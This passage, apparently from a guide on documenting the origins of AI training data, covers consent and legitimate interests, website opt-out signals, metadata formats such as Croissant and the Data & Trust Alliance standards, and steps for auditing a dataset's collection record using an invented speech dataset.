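In June 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, published guidance that accepts legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for training on scraped data. The CNIL expects developers to decide in advance what they will collect, delete personal data they turn out not to need, and leave out sites that use robots.txt or similar means to object to scraping. In April 2025, the EDPB (2025) listed guidelines on web scraping among its next tasks.

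The weakness of legitimate interests as a legal basis is that the developer decides for itself whether its interests outweigh those of the people in the data. People can challenge that decision only if they know about it, and those whose data was collected in a web crawl seldom do. Publishing the assessment, or at least a dated summary, partly corrects this. Stating only "Legal basis: legitimate interests" doesn't help, because readers can't tell whether the developer made an assessment at all.

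### How quickly websites withdrew permission

The share of the web that restricts AI crawlers has grown so fast that a statement about opt-outs is of little use without a date. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public text collections derived from Common Crawl. It covered the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, plus a random 10,000 from the ten million sites that all three share. It tracked each site's robots.txt and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Internet Archive's saved copies.

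Text counted as restricted by robots.txt if its site completely blocked at least one crawler run by the main AI developers or archives. The restricted share of text in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The change was greatest among news sites, where nearly 45% of the text was restricted. Terms of service restricted even more text. About 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, though that estimate has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

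C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl. Even if its makers obeyed every robots.txt file at the time, C4 could still contain a great deal of text whose hosts now object. The statement "We respected robots.txt", though true of the original crawl, would then mislead anyone who trains on C4 today.

The signals also contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues found sites whose terms forbid crawling but which have no robots.txt file (35.1%), and others with a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms (20.3%). These may be percentages of some smaller group, because they also found that almost all the large sites now have both documents. Mismatches can arise because a site's terms can prohibit commercial use, while robots.txt can only name crawlers and the pages they should avoid.

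Site owners have to name each crawler they want to block, so the best-known companies are blocked most. Among the largest sites in C4, restrictions on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. Many site owners may not have known the name of Meta's crawler, so these differences probably do not reflect their opinions of the companies alone. About 4.5% of sites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but had not blocked its actual crawler. A record that lists opt-outs should therefore give the crawler's name. A conscientious collector would also treat a ban on several AI crawlers as a ban on its own crawler.

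Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers follow the kind of site rules that Longpre and colleagues measured. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, they tracked 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites for 40 days while changing the robots.txt rules. The bots were less likely to obey strict rules than lenient ones, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. One university's sites may not be typical, but the result is reason enough to ask for crawl logs rather than accept a general assurance of compliance.

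### Opt-out standards in late 2026

Websites still have no agreed way to allow search engines while refusing AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. By June the group had reported that it was nearly done, according to *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* by its chairs, Nottingham and Krishnan (2025). A last call for comments that September did not produce consensus, and the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, as the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows. At a meeting in March 2026, the chair reported that the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary.

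Keller and Thomson's draft of 19 August 2026, which carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus, has only two categories left: AI model training and search. A site would write "train-ai=n" to refuse the first and "search=y" to allow the second. If two statements conflict, the refusal applies. The draft has no means of enforcement and does not specify how to treat an unknown preference.

A record should describe the signal itself and not just its presence, for two reasons. First, the draft defines AI model training as training models that generate synthetic content. Face recognition models don't generate any, so a photographer who put "train-ai=n" on a site would have stated no preference about a project like Diversity in Faces. Second, the format is case-sensitive. If a site owner types "Train-AI=n", software that follows the draft will treat the preference as unknown, and the collector's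 log will show no preference even though the owner refused.

Other groups are not waiting for a formal standard. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, has published a second version of its opt-out advice for publishers. It expects that two proprietary schemes, RSL or Content Signals, may become the default if no formal standard arrives, though it would prefer an open one. Creative Commons began work on a way for authors to signal their wishes about AI, but the project is no longer limited to preferences because these have proved so easy to ignore, according to its *Update on CC Signals* (2026). It plans an early test version of its first legal tool for the beginning of 2027 (Creative Commons, *CC Signals*).

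Until one opt-out standard is widely adopted, a collector should list every opt-out signal it checked for and the date it checked. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether "no opt-outs found" means the crawler checked for one kind of signal or five.

### Data from a product's own users

Companies also train models on what people type, upload or record while using a product. Consent is easier to record incorrectly in these cases because users agreed to terms in order to send messages or store photographs, but the company now wants the data for another purpose. Under the GDPR, a company that reuses data without fresh consent generally has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the effects on people, and the safeguards.

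A company's own users are more likely to expect it to use their data, which helps the company. But because it has their email addresses, it can't claim, as a crawler operator can, that it has no way to reach millions of people.

The question becomes harder when the data changes hands. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data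 of under-18s.

If the new owner later trains a model on those chats, "Users accepted the terms of service" would be a poor entry, because people wrote the chats to a companion run by a different company, and some will have described friends and relatives who never had an account. A usable record would name Character.AI as the collecting party and the buyer as the recipient. It would attach the terms and privacy notice in force when each chat took place, including the passages on training and on a sale of the business. It would also describe how the company determined who was under 18, because leaving out minors' data works only if the ages are right. Finally, it would give the date users learned of the sale, how long they had to delete their chats before the transfer, and how many did.

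All this is much easier to assemble if the company stores the version of the notice with each item from the start. A firm in bankruptcy has few staff left who remember the terms from three years earlier.

### Whether consent can work at web scale

Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued during the Diversity in Faces affair that companies should get explicit consent from everyone whose face they use. He accepted that this would sometimes be hard, but thought companies should have to deal with the difficulty. His position is strong because difficulty doesn't normally excuse skipping permission. For example, a hospital can't use the number of patients as a reason to enrol them in a trial without asking.

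The practical objection to requiring consent is that a collector often can't find out whom to ask. A forum post may be signed with a pseudonym and mention three other people by first name. To get their consent, the collector would first have to identify them, which is a greater intrusion than storing the post. Cost is another obstacle, as FHIBE showed, and some people may not want to be asked. David Luebke of the chip maker Nvidia, which had trained an image generator on 70,000 openly licensed Flickr portraits, guessed that many people don't care or would be glad to take part. For those who object, Nvidia provided a search tool and a tag, "no_cv", to keep their pictures out of computer-vision research. This costs little, but it leaves the work to people who mostly don't know that the tag exists.

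Longpre and colleagues warn that blanket bans on crawlers also block archives and academic researchers, who have cited Common Crawl in more than 10,000 articles. If developers obey the restrictions, their data will shift away from news and forums and towards older material. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting site owners choose which uses to allow, such as search only or non-commercial AI only, instead of listing individual crawlers. This would give site owners more control over how their pages are used, but the people described on those pages would still have no say.

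Some developers have tried to avoid the problem by using only permitted material. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Llama 2 7B and others trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. This is good evidence that models of that size, which are small by today's standards, don't need unlicensed text. But the permission comes from the rights holder. An openly licensed encyclopedia still contains biographies of living people who were not asked for theirs.

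The case for individual consent is strongest when the data is intimate or identifies people by physical traits, and when a small dataset is enough. Examples include a benchmark of faces, a set of recorded voices and a collection of private chats. A developer that uses billions of web pages can't realistically ask everyone, but it can still write "no" in the consent field and give the legal basis and the date it last checked for objections.

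## Writing the record in a standard format

A publisher that knows how its data was collected, what people agreed to and who collected it still has to record these facts where readers will look for them. Some readers are now programs, which can find only the facts that a format has a field for. Most current formats cover the collection method fairly well, but several have no field for consent, and most do not distinguish the party that collected the data from the party that assembled or released the dataset.

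The oldest of these formats, the datasheet, is written in ordinary prose. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, released version 1.0.0 of its provenance standards in 2024. OASIS, a technical standards organisation, is turning them into a formal specification, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents a draft dated 7 May. The Croissant format reached version 1.1 in January 2026, and an older, separate vocabulary adds "responsible AI" fields to it. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft template in July, and *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets it out field by field.

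| Format | Method | Consent | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Questions on mechanism, sampling and dates | Questions on notice, consent and withdrawal, with the exact wording | A question on who did the collecting and their pay |
| Alliance standards 1.0.0 | "Generation method", in the provenance group | The consent language shown to people | "Origin", separate from the issuer |
| OASIS draft, May 2026 | Builds on the Alliance's fields; may change | Builds on the Alliance's fields; may change | Builds on the Alliance's fields; may change |
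| Croissant 1.1 | An activity attached to the dataset, a file or a column | No field | An agent attached in the same way; "creator" and "publisher" are separate fields |
| Croissant responsible-AI vocabulary 1.0 | Text fields for process, type, raw data and missing data; a date field for the timeframe | No field | No field |
| NIST draft, July 2026 | "Data Acquisition Methods", optional | "Consent Procedures", recommended in some cases | No separate field; "Authors, Creators, and Developers" recommended |

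MLCommons left dataset creators out of the responsible-AI vocabulary because it expected Croissant's core fields to cover them. Those fields include a creator and a publisher, but a company that combines purchased recordings with its own is the creator of the new dataset even though it collected only part of it. The vocabulary has a field for the demographics of the people who labelled the data, but none for the demographics of the people who collected it. Its closest field to consent lists sensitive attributes such as gender and age, which indicate why consent might matter but don't record whether anyone gave it.

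Version 1.0 of the vocabulary dates from March 2024 and seems to be the newest. In December 2025, contributor JoanGi (2025) proposed linking the main Croissant specification to version 1.1, but a reviewer replied that no such version existed yet.

NIST's draft has a consent field, but Amironesei and Dunietz recommend it only if the publisher collected the data "using procedures that would require informed consent". A company that scraped a forum could decide that its procedure didn't require consent and leave the field empty, although readers have good reason to want an explicit "no" for scraped data. Even recommended fields are optional, so a publisher can conform to NIST's default template without stating the method, the consent procedure or the creator. Anyone can write a stricter version for a particular discipline, and a medical version would presumably require the consent field. NIST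 took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the final text to the American committee that works on international AI standards, so the condition on the consent field could still change.

### The Alliance standards and their successor

The Alliance's version 1.0.0 has 22 fields, with eight about the source, six about provenance and eight about use, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of an independent project that demonstrates them. The group names can mislead. In the outline of the schema that a member posted to the OASIS committee's forum, the "source" group contains the issuer, which is the Alliance's word for the publisher. The original collector is recorded under "origin" in the "provenance" group. Both entries include an address, so they are meant for organisations. A separate entry covers the geographical origin of the data.

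Separate entries for issuer and origin make this the machine-readable format that most clearly distinguishes the publisher from the collector. A company that publishes recordings it bought enters itself as issuer and, if the vendor made the recordings, the vendor as origin. If the vendor bought them from someone else, the company has to find out who made them.

Consent comes up within the eight areas that the Alliance considers essential, but it is not an area of its own. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists these areas, which include legal rights, privacy and restrictions. CMS Critic reports that version 1.0.0 improved how suppliers present the wording people saw when a company collected their personal data, and the CDP Institute includes consent at the time of collection in what a buyer learns.

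OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* planned a standard with metadata for whole databases, tables and columns, with first drafts due by mid-2025 and the finished version by the end of that year. The committee did not vote on its draft until spring 2026. *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026) records yes votes from six of the eight voting members, all of whom worked for Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data. That is a narrow base for a standard meant for every industry, though Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat also backed the charter, and the draft then went out for public comment.

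The public review closed on 12 June 2026, and the draft does not appear to have reached a later stage since. A company starting now can fill in the Alliance's fields and state that it used version 1.0.0. Most of that work should carry over to the OASIS standard, because the committee started from the same version, but the company shouldn't claim to meet the standard while it is still a draft.

### IBM's trial

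IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes the main published test of the Alliance standards. IBM was not a neutral tester, because it was one of the 19 companies that wrote the standards and one of its senior executives, Rob Thomas, chaired the project.

IBM first compared the standards with its own requirements for data used to develop foundation models. It wanted to know whether the fields contained enough information to judge a dataset for pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment, evaluation, and synthetic data generation. IBM's dataset developers and researchers, some experienced and some not, then applied the standards to datasets with no third-party data, datasets that included proprietary third-party data, and datasets that contained hate speech, profanity or other explicit material. Members of IBM's AI ethics teams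 checked the entries for completeness and accuracy, and went through them with the people who wrote them.

The testers ran into difficulties, which IBM attributed mostly to how the standards and their guidance were presented, not to a lack of expertise. This fits what Heger and colleagues found when they gave practitioners the datasheet questions without guidance.

An earlier version asked whether the data was anonymised. IBM's most useful recommendation was that the Alliance instead ask which specific tool was used to protect privacy, because "anonymised" has various legal definitions and a correct answer requires knowing them. Suppose an engineer deletes the speakers' names from a set of voice recordings. The engineer may honestly write "anonymised", although a friend could still recognise a voice. The engineer could confidently write "We deleted names with our script strip_names 1.4 and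 did not alter the voices", and a lawyer could decide what that means legally. Gebru and colleagues had received similar advice when they dropped their question about regulatory compliance. The Alliance seems to have taken IBM's advice, since CMS Critic's account of version 1.0.0 mentions privacy-enhancing technologies.

IBM also wanted to make the data's intended use a required field, so that reviewers could more easily compare it with the licence.

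The result that people quote is a cut in the time IBM needed to clear data for use, which OASIS's charter gives as 58% for third-party data and 62% for data that IBM owned or generated. The charter doesn't mention that IBM also changed its technology and its review process during the same period. IBM acknowledges that these changes contributed, and calls the standards a "meaningful contributing factor".

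IBM reports no comparison that would show how much the standards contributed, such as a group of reviewers who had the new technology and process but the old metadata. Its case study also doesn't give the number of datasets or testers. Better metadata should help most with other people's data, where the missing facts are hardest to find, but the percentage saving was slightly larger for IBM's own data. The general changes to IBM's process may well account for much of the saving. The trial is better evidence about which fields confuse people than about how much time a company will save.

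### Entities, activities and agents

Croissant records a dataset's origins with PROV, a model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. *PROV-XML* (Moreau, 2012) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a photograph. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, such as a crawl or a recording session. An *agent* is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A few standard relations connect them:

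- "was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it
- "was attributed to" links an entity to an agent
- "was derived from" links an entity to an earlier entity

These are enough to describe a simple collection. Suppose a radio station records an interview, and a researcher later cuts a ten-second clip from it. The interview and the clip are entities, and the clip derives from the interview. The recording and the cutting are separate activities, each with its own date, and the cutting generated the clip. The station is the agent for the interview, and the researcher is the agent for the clip. A record that listed only one "source" and one date would lose most of this information.

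One MLCommons example describes a file, raw_data.csv, generated by an activity labelled "Web Crawl 2023-10". The activity ended at noon on 1 October 2023, and its agent is the Common Crawl Foundation, which operated the crawler. This attribution applies only to that file. If the dataset also includes a file of survey answers, the publisher can attach a different activity to it and name the polling company as the agent, without changing the dataset-level creator and publisher fields.

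PROV's generality has drawbacks. According to the Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework, PROV is more a framework for describing any kind of provenance than a single standard, and people normally have to adapt it to their own field, which can make the results hard to use in another. The relation "attributed to" also doesn't specify what the agent did, so a file attributed to a vendor could be one that the vendor recorded or merely resold. Another relation, "was associated with", links an agent to an activity, so a publisher can use it to tie the vendor to the recording itself. At a minimum, the activity's label should make the role clear, as in "Recording by Calder Audio".

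Software may also ignore all of this information, because MLCommons leaves it to whoever reads a Croissant file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies such as PROV. A program can load the data correctly without reading who collected it.

### Use conditions are not consent

Croissant 1.1 also lets publishers use a machine-readable field called usageInfo to state what people may do with a dataset or part of it. The simplest entry is a code from the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a list of standard terms common in health research. For example, DUO_0000042 means "General Research Use". MLCommons recommends ODRL, a W3C language, for expressing combinations of permissions and limits. A publisher can use DUO and ODRL together to allow only non-commercial research on one disease.

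This helps honest users. A company's download tool could detect the non-commercial condition and stop before an engineer trained a product on the data. But MLCommons (2026), announcing Croissant 1.1, calls the feature "automated enforcement of consent and licensing", which is too strong, particularly for consent.

A use condition is an offer from the publisher to the user, and the people in the data are not a party to it. It doesn't record whether they agreed, when they agreed, or what wording they saw. A publisher could scrape recordings of a thousand speakers and mark them "General Research Use", and every program would accept the file. A program that compares a planned use with the condition has no way to check whether the condition reflects what the speakers wanted.

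Publishers can also get the conditions wrong, as one of MLCommons' own examples shows. The text describes a policy that allows general research use for non-commercial purposes, but the code beneath it permits "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use". A program that checks the code would deny access to a linguist whose non-commercial research the text allows. Before release, someone should restate the coded condition in plain words and compare it with the consent form.

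Machine-readable consent records have a separate format. The Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group's *DPV Schemas for implementing Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC 27560:2023* defines how to write the ISO specification's dated consent events in a form that software can exchange. The group works under W3C's agreements, but the schemas are not a W3C standard. The consent records stay private, though a publisher can derive the public conditions of use from the consent form that the records refer to.

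### A record for 12,000 voice clips

Datasets with several origins show the limits of each format best. Larkfield Voices is an invented set of 12,000 clips of English speech from an invented Dublin company, Larkfield Speech. The company recorded 7,000 clips through its own app, bought 3,000 from a vendor and cut 2,000 from podcasts. Its record in prose could read:

> Larkfield Speech published Larkfield Voices 1.0 on 1 July 2026. It contains 12,000 clips, each 3 to 15 seconds long. In the clip table, the "part" column gives each clip's part (A, B or C), and the "consent" column contains "form 2", "reported" or "none". Part A contains 7,000 clips that we recorded. From 3 February to 28 April 2026, adults in Ireland read sentences aloud into our app (version 2.3) on their own phones. We recruited them through advertisements in two newspapers, without a sampling frame. Form 2 (attached) has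 separate boxes for research and for commercial speech recognition, and it rules out voice cloning. Of the 390 people who signed up, 38 refused commercial use, and we left out their recordings. Everyone received €10 for about half an hour, whichever boxes they ticked. The other 352 people made 7,412 recordings. We dropped 371 that were silent or interrupted, and deleted 41 clips from two people who withdrew before release. Our legal basis is consent. Part B contains 3,000 clips that we bought from Calder Audio, which delivered them on 20 April 2026 as "UK Voices 2". Calder states in its datasheet of 12 January 2026 that it recorded 600 adults in Britain and that all of them signed a release for "AI development". We have not seen the release. On 4 May and 2 June we asked Calder for the release, the recording dates and the type of microphone, and had no reply by 1 July. We did not ask what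 the speakers were paid. Because we do not know whether the release names us, we rely on legitimate interests and not on consent (assessment of 15 April attached). Calder emailed our privacy notice to the speakers on 22 April and sent us the log. Our contract allows us to share these clips for non-commercial research only. Part C contains 2,000 clips from podcasts. From 9 to 11 March 2026, we downloaded 131 episodes of 25 podcasts from their public feeds. We chose the podcasts by hand from those with a CC BY 4.0 licence, and our software cut out passages with a single speaker. We did not ask any speaker for consent. Our legal basis is legitimate interests (assessment of 2 March attached). On 16 March we emailed our privacy notice to the hosts and asked them to forward it to their guests, but we do not know how many did. Two hosts objected, and we removed their 164 clips. We read each site's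 robots.txt on 9 March, found no rule against downloading the audio, and did not look for other opt-out signals. We have not counted the speakers. We do not know the recording dates because the feeds give only publication dates, from 2019 to 2025.

"Consent: yes" on the download page would have been true for 7,000 clips, based on a second-hand report for 3,000, and false for 2,000. A company that wants to train a commercial speech recogniser can see that Part A is suitable and that the contract prohibits this use of Part B. It would have to check its own legal position for Part C.

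The reason given beside each gap also helps a user decide what to try next. Calder might answer if someone else asked about the microphones, and nobody has yet asked about pay.

### The same record as structured data

The extract below records the main facts in Croissant 1.1. It omits web addresses, licences, checksums and the lines that define the abbreviations.

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
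  "name": "Larkfield Voices",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "sdVersion": "1.0.0",
  "datePublished": "2026-07-01",
  "creator": {"@type": "Organization", "name": "Larkfield Speech"},
  "publisher": {"@type": "Organization", "name": "Larkfield Speech"},
  "rai:dataCollection": "Three parts with different methods. See each file.",
  "distribution": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "part-a.zip",
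      "description": "7,000 clips. Consent: yes, form 2.",
      "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
        "@type": "prov:Activity",
        "prov:label": "Recording in Larkfield app 2.3",
        "prov:startedAtTime": "2026-02-03T00:00:00Z",
        "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-04-28T23:59:59Z"
      },
      "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
        "@type": "prov:Agent", "prov:label": "Larkfield Speech"
      }
    },
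    {
      "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "part-b.zip",
      "description": "3,000 clips. Consent: reported by vendor, release not seen. Recording dates: UNKNOWN, no reply by 2026-07-01. Microphones: UNKNOWN, no reply by 2026-07-01. Pay: NOT ASKED.",
      "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
        "@type": "prov:Activity",
        "prov:label": "Recording by Calder Audio"
      },
      "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
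        "@type": "prov:Agent", "prov:label": "Calder Audio"
      }
    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "part-c.zip",
      "description": "2,000 clips. Consent: no, not requested. Speakers: NOT COUNTED. Recording dates: UNKNOWN, feeds give publication dates only.",
      "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
        "@type": "prov:Activity",
        "prov:label": "Podcast download by Larkfield Speech",
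        "prov:startedAtTime": "2026-03-09T00:00:00Z",
        "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-03-11T23:59:59Z"
      },
      "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
        "@type": "prov:Agent", "prov:label": "Larkfield Speech"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Larkfield is the creator and publisher of the whole dataset, but the second file names Calder as the agent. Without that entry, a reader would reasonably assume Larkfield had recorded everything.

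Croissant has no field for consent, so consent goes in the free-text description. A person will find it there, but a search engine can't reliably filter on it. A developer's program has to use the consent column in the clip table instead.

Part B has no start or end time. A date field can't hold the word "unknown", and somebody filling in a form may enter the delivery date just to get past the error message. It is better to leave the date out and explain the gap in the description, since a missing date on its own looks like an oversight. NIST's draft, by contrast, explicitly lets publishers give the collection period as approximate or unknown.

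The responsible-AI vocabulary allows only one description of the collection process per dataset, so the extract uses that description to refer readers to the files. The vocabulary's timeframe field accepts several dates, but readers couldn't tell which dates belonged to which of the three parts. The field for the type of collection would have the same problem and is also easy to fill in incorrectly.

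The extract has two version numbers, "version" for the data and "sdVersion" for the description. If Calder sends its release form in September, Larkfield can correct the record and raise "sdVersion" while the clips stay the same. Anyone who had relied on the older description could then see that it had changed. NIST's draft requires a version number for the documentation, and the other formats would be better if they did too. MLCommons also strongly recommends a checksum for every file in a versioned dataset, which ties a description to the exact files it describes.

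### Which format suits which publisher

The datasheet is the best starting point for a research group releasing one dataset. It is the only format in the table with detailed questions on method, consent and collector, and it needs no technical skill. It works badly for anyone who has to compare hundreds of datasets, because a program can't easily extract the answers.

A group that publishes on a hosting site should add a Croissant file, which dataset search engines can read and some sites generate from existing documentation. Vanschoren and colleagues explain that the NeurIPS datasets track requires submissions to include this file, along with responsible-AI fields. A generated file will probably need manual editing, because the site's records show who uploaded the data but not who collected it. A sentence in the description is enough if all the data came from one source, but if there were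 several, it is worth spending an extra hour to record the provenance of each file.

Companies that buy and sell data have more use for the Alliance standards, which have fields for what their compliance staff need to know: who issued the data, who created it, where it may be stored and what the licence permits. A buyer can put the list of fields into the contract and refuse delivery until the vendor has filled it in. Larkfield could have avoided its unanswered emails this way. The fields cover little about sampling or failed recordings, so a buyer who intends to train a model should also ask for a datasheet.

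A public body or a large supplier that expects customers to demand formal conformity may prefer to wait for the standard based on NIST's draft. Until then, it can use the draft as a checklist and treat the three optional or recommended fields on method, consent and creator as compulsory.

Publishers that rely on continuing consent, such as a hospital whose patients can withdraw at any time, need a private system of consent records in addition to the public record, whichever format they choose for it. They can then take the public record's totals from that system at every release.

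Records kept in two formats may become inconsistent. Larkfield might correct the consent entry in its datasheet but forget to update the Croissant file, and some users would go on reading the old consent entry. The simplest precaution is to keep the prose record as the master copy, generate or update the structured file from it at each release, and state in both which one applies if they differ.

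## Checking whether a record is complete and true

A structured file can pass every automatic check and still name the wrong collector, because the software tests the file's format, not its facts. A reviewer has to find missing information and then verify some of what is recorded. The steps below start with the quickest, so a reviewer with only an hour can stop partway and still report something useful. Several examples again use StopCheck and Larkfield Voices, the invented datasets on bus stops and recorded speech.

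### 1. Look for blanks and boilerplate

The reviewer first lists which of these facts are missing: method, instrument, dates, sampling frame, collecting party, consent and legal basis. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, adds some that are easy to forget, such as an independent ethics review, an audit and a process for removing records. Its questions cover whether the document mentions each of these, so they catch omissions, but a vague sentence with the right words will also pass.

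Boilerplate is text that would be equally true of almost any dataset. A quick test is to substitute another dataset's name and see whether the sentence still works. "The dataset may contain demographic bias" still works, and NeurIPS gives nearly the same sentence as an example of what not to write. Searching the web for a distinctive phrase can also reveal copied text, such as the paragraph about safety raters that MLCommons repeated in its example for an unrelated text collection.

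### 2. Compare the record with the paper, the host page and the upstream source

Different people often write a dataset's documents at different times, so disagreements between the documents show where to look more closely. The first facts to compare are the number of items, the dates, the collecting party and the licence.

The numbers should also add up. Larkfield made 7,412 recordings for Part A, dropped 371 and deleted 41, which leaves the 7,000 it published. Two of the 352 speakers withdrew, so the files should contain at most 350 voices. If a reviewer counts 360 speaker IDs, either the record or the files are wrong.

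Host pages are particularly unreliable about licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and compared the results with popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. A reviewer should look for the licence on the original creator's page, and do the same for each parent dataset. The project's free Data Provenance Explorer already provides some of this information for many of the datasets used to fine-tune language models.

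The appendix is worth reading too. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) found that 67% of 238 dataset papers gave the licence in an appendix or supplement, and only 23% in the main text. If two documents disagree, the one written closer to the time of collection is usually more reliable, as with a crawl log from the day of the download and a conference summary written a year later.

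### 3. Check the date and scope of the consent form

The reviewer needs a blank copy of every version of the consent form, and should check that the form is dated before the collector received the first item. The item itself can be older than the form. For example, people in Sony's FHIBE dataset could submit photographs they had already taken, so it was fine for them to sign the form after taking the photograph.

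Version names can point to earlier versions of a document. Larkfield's speakers signed "form 2", which suggests there was a form 1. A reviewer should ask what that form contained and whether anyone made recordings under it.

The reviewer should next check whether the consent form covers the planned use. Form 2 rules out voice cloning, so a company that wants to clone voices has no consent to do so, even though the entry "Consent: yes, form 2" is accurate. If a publisher won't release even a blank form, the reviewer should treat its consent as reported but unconfirmed.

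### 4. Trace a sample of items

The reviewer picks items at random from each part of the dataset and traces each one to its origin. The first hundred rows are not a random sample, because files are often sorted by date or source.

How to trace an item depends on what it is. A camera usually stores *Exif data*, such as the camera model and the time, in the image file. For StopCheck's photographs, this data should list an iPhone 14 and a date between 3 March and 11 April 2025, unless the council removed it before release. For a podcast clip, the reviewer finds the episode, listens to the passage and reads the licence. Signed consent forms are private, so the publisher has to look them up. The reviewer should choose which speaker IDs to check, because the publisher could otherwise pick people whose forms it has already found.

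Many attempts to trace data to its original source will fail. Hong and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, for the 168 résumés they had matched to real people in CommonPool, and found saved copies of only 70 of the web addresses. They did trace a military document with a US Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had taken the image from a different site, so the image would have stayed available even if the account holder had deleted the original.

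### 5. Ask the collecting party

Some facts exist only in the memory or private files of the people who did the work. In accounting, an audit checks a firm's records against the activities they describe, while assurance also examines the process that produced the records. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI, and its procedure includes interviews with the people responsible for each stage of a system, from its leaders to its users.

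The evidence for this approach comes from trials on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and from interviews with six experts about the approach. This evidence is early and concerns whole AI systems rather than datasets. The approach still suits collection records, because the person who wrote the record may never have met a participant. A reviewer should ask to speak to whoever ran the collection.

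Anyone checking a record should ask for facts or documents. Someone who doesn't know the answer can easily say yes to "Is the record accurate?" but will find it hard to answer "How many people refused, and who counted them?" For Larkfield Voices, questions about Part B should go to Calder Audio, the vendor that says it recorded those clips.

### 6. Write down what could not be confirmed

A review that ends in "approved" hides the difference between a fact that someone checked and a fact that nobody challenged. A short note is more useful:

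> We checked Larkfield Voices 1.0.0 from 1 to 15 September 2026. We confirmed the number of clips in each part, the date of form 2 (19 January 2026, before the first recording), and that there were signed forms for all 30 speakers we picked from Part A. The consent and recording method for Part B are reported but not confirmed. We wrote to Calder Audio on 1 September and had no reply by 15 September. For one podcast episode out of 30, the episode's page contradicts the recorded licence. The page is now marked "all rights reserved", and we do not know how it was marked in March. We did not check whether anyone made recordings under form 1.

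A company that needs only Part A can see that one question about form 1 remains open. For Part C, Larkfield downloaded only 131 episodes, so checking every licence would be quicker than working out what one bad result in 30 means.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Publicly available" in the consent entry | Nobody asked for consent | Read it as "no" and look for a legal basis |
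| "We collected the data", with no method | The data came from a scrape, an API or another dataset | Ask which |
| No refusals, failures or exclusions | Nobody counted them | Ask for the collection log |
| A consent form newer than the first item | It replaced an earlier form, or someone wrote it for the release | Ask for every version |
| One date or method for several sources | The author described only the main source | Ask for an entry for each part |
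| Different item counts in the record and the files | The record describes another version | Compare version numbers and checksums |
| Another organisation's name inside the files | The publisher bought or copied the data | Trace that organisation |

These signs often have innocent explanations. Wu and colleagues found that authors used "exporting", "downloading", "requesting" and "collecting" so loosely that outsiders could not tell how the authors had obtained the data. Asking the authors a single question may clear that up.

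### What a sample can show

The CommonPool audit shows how much a sample can reveal and how large it sometimes has to be. In the datasheet published with *DataComp* (2023), CommonPool's makers warned that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset" and that their face-blurring software might miss some people. Both statements were true, but readers couldn't tell from them whether to expect a handful of cases or millions.

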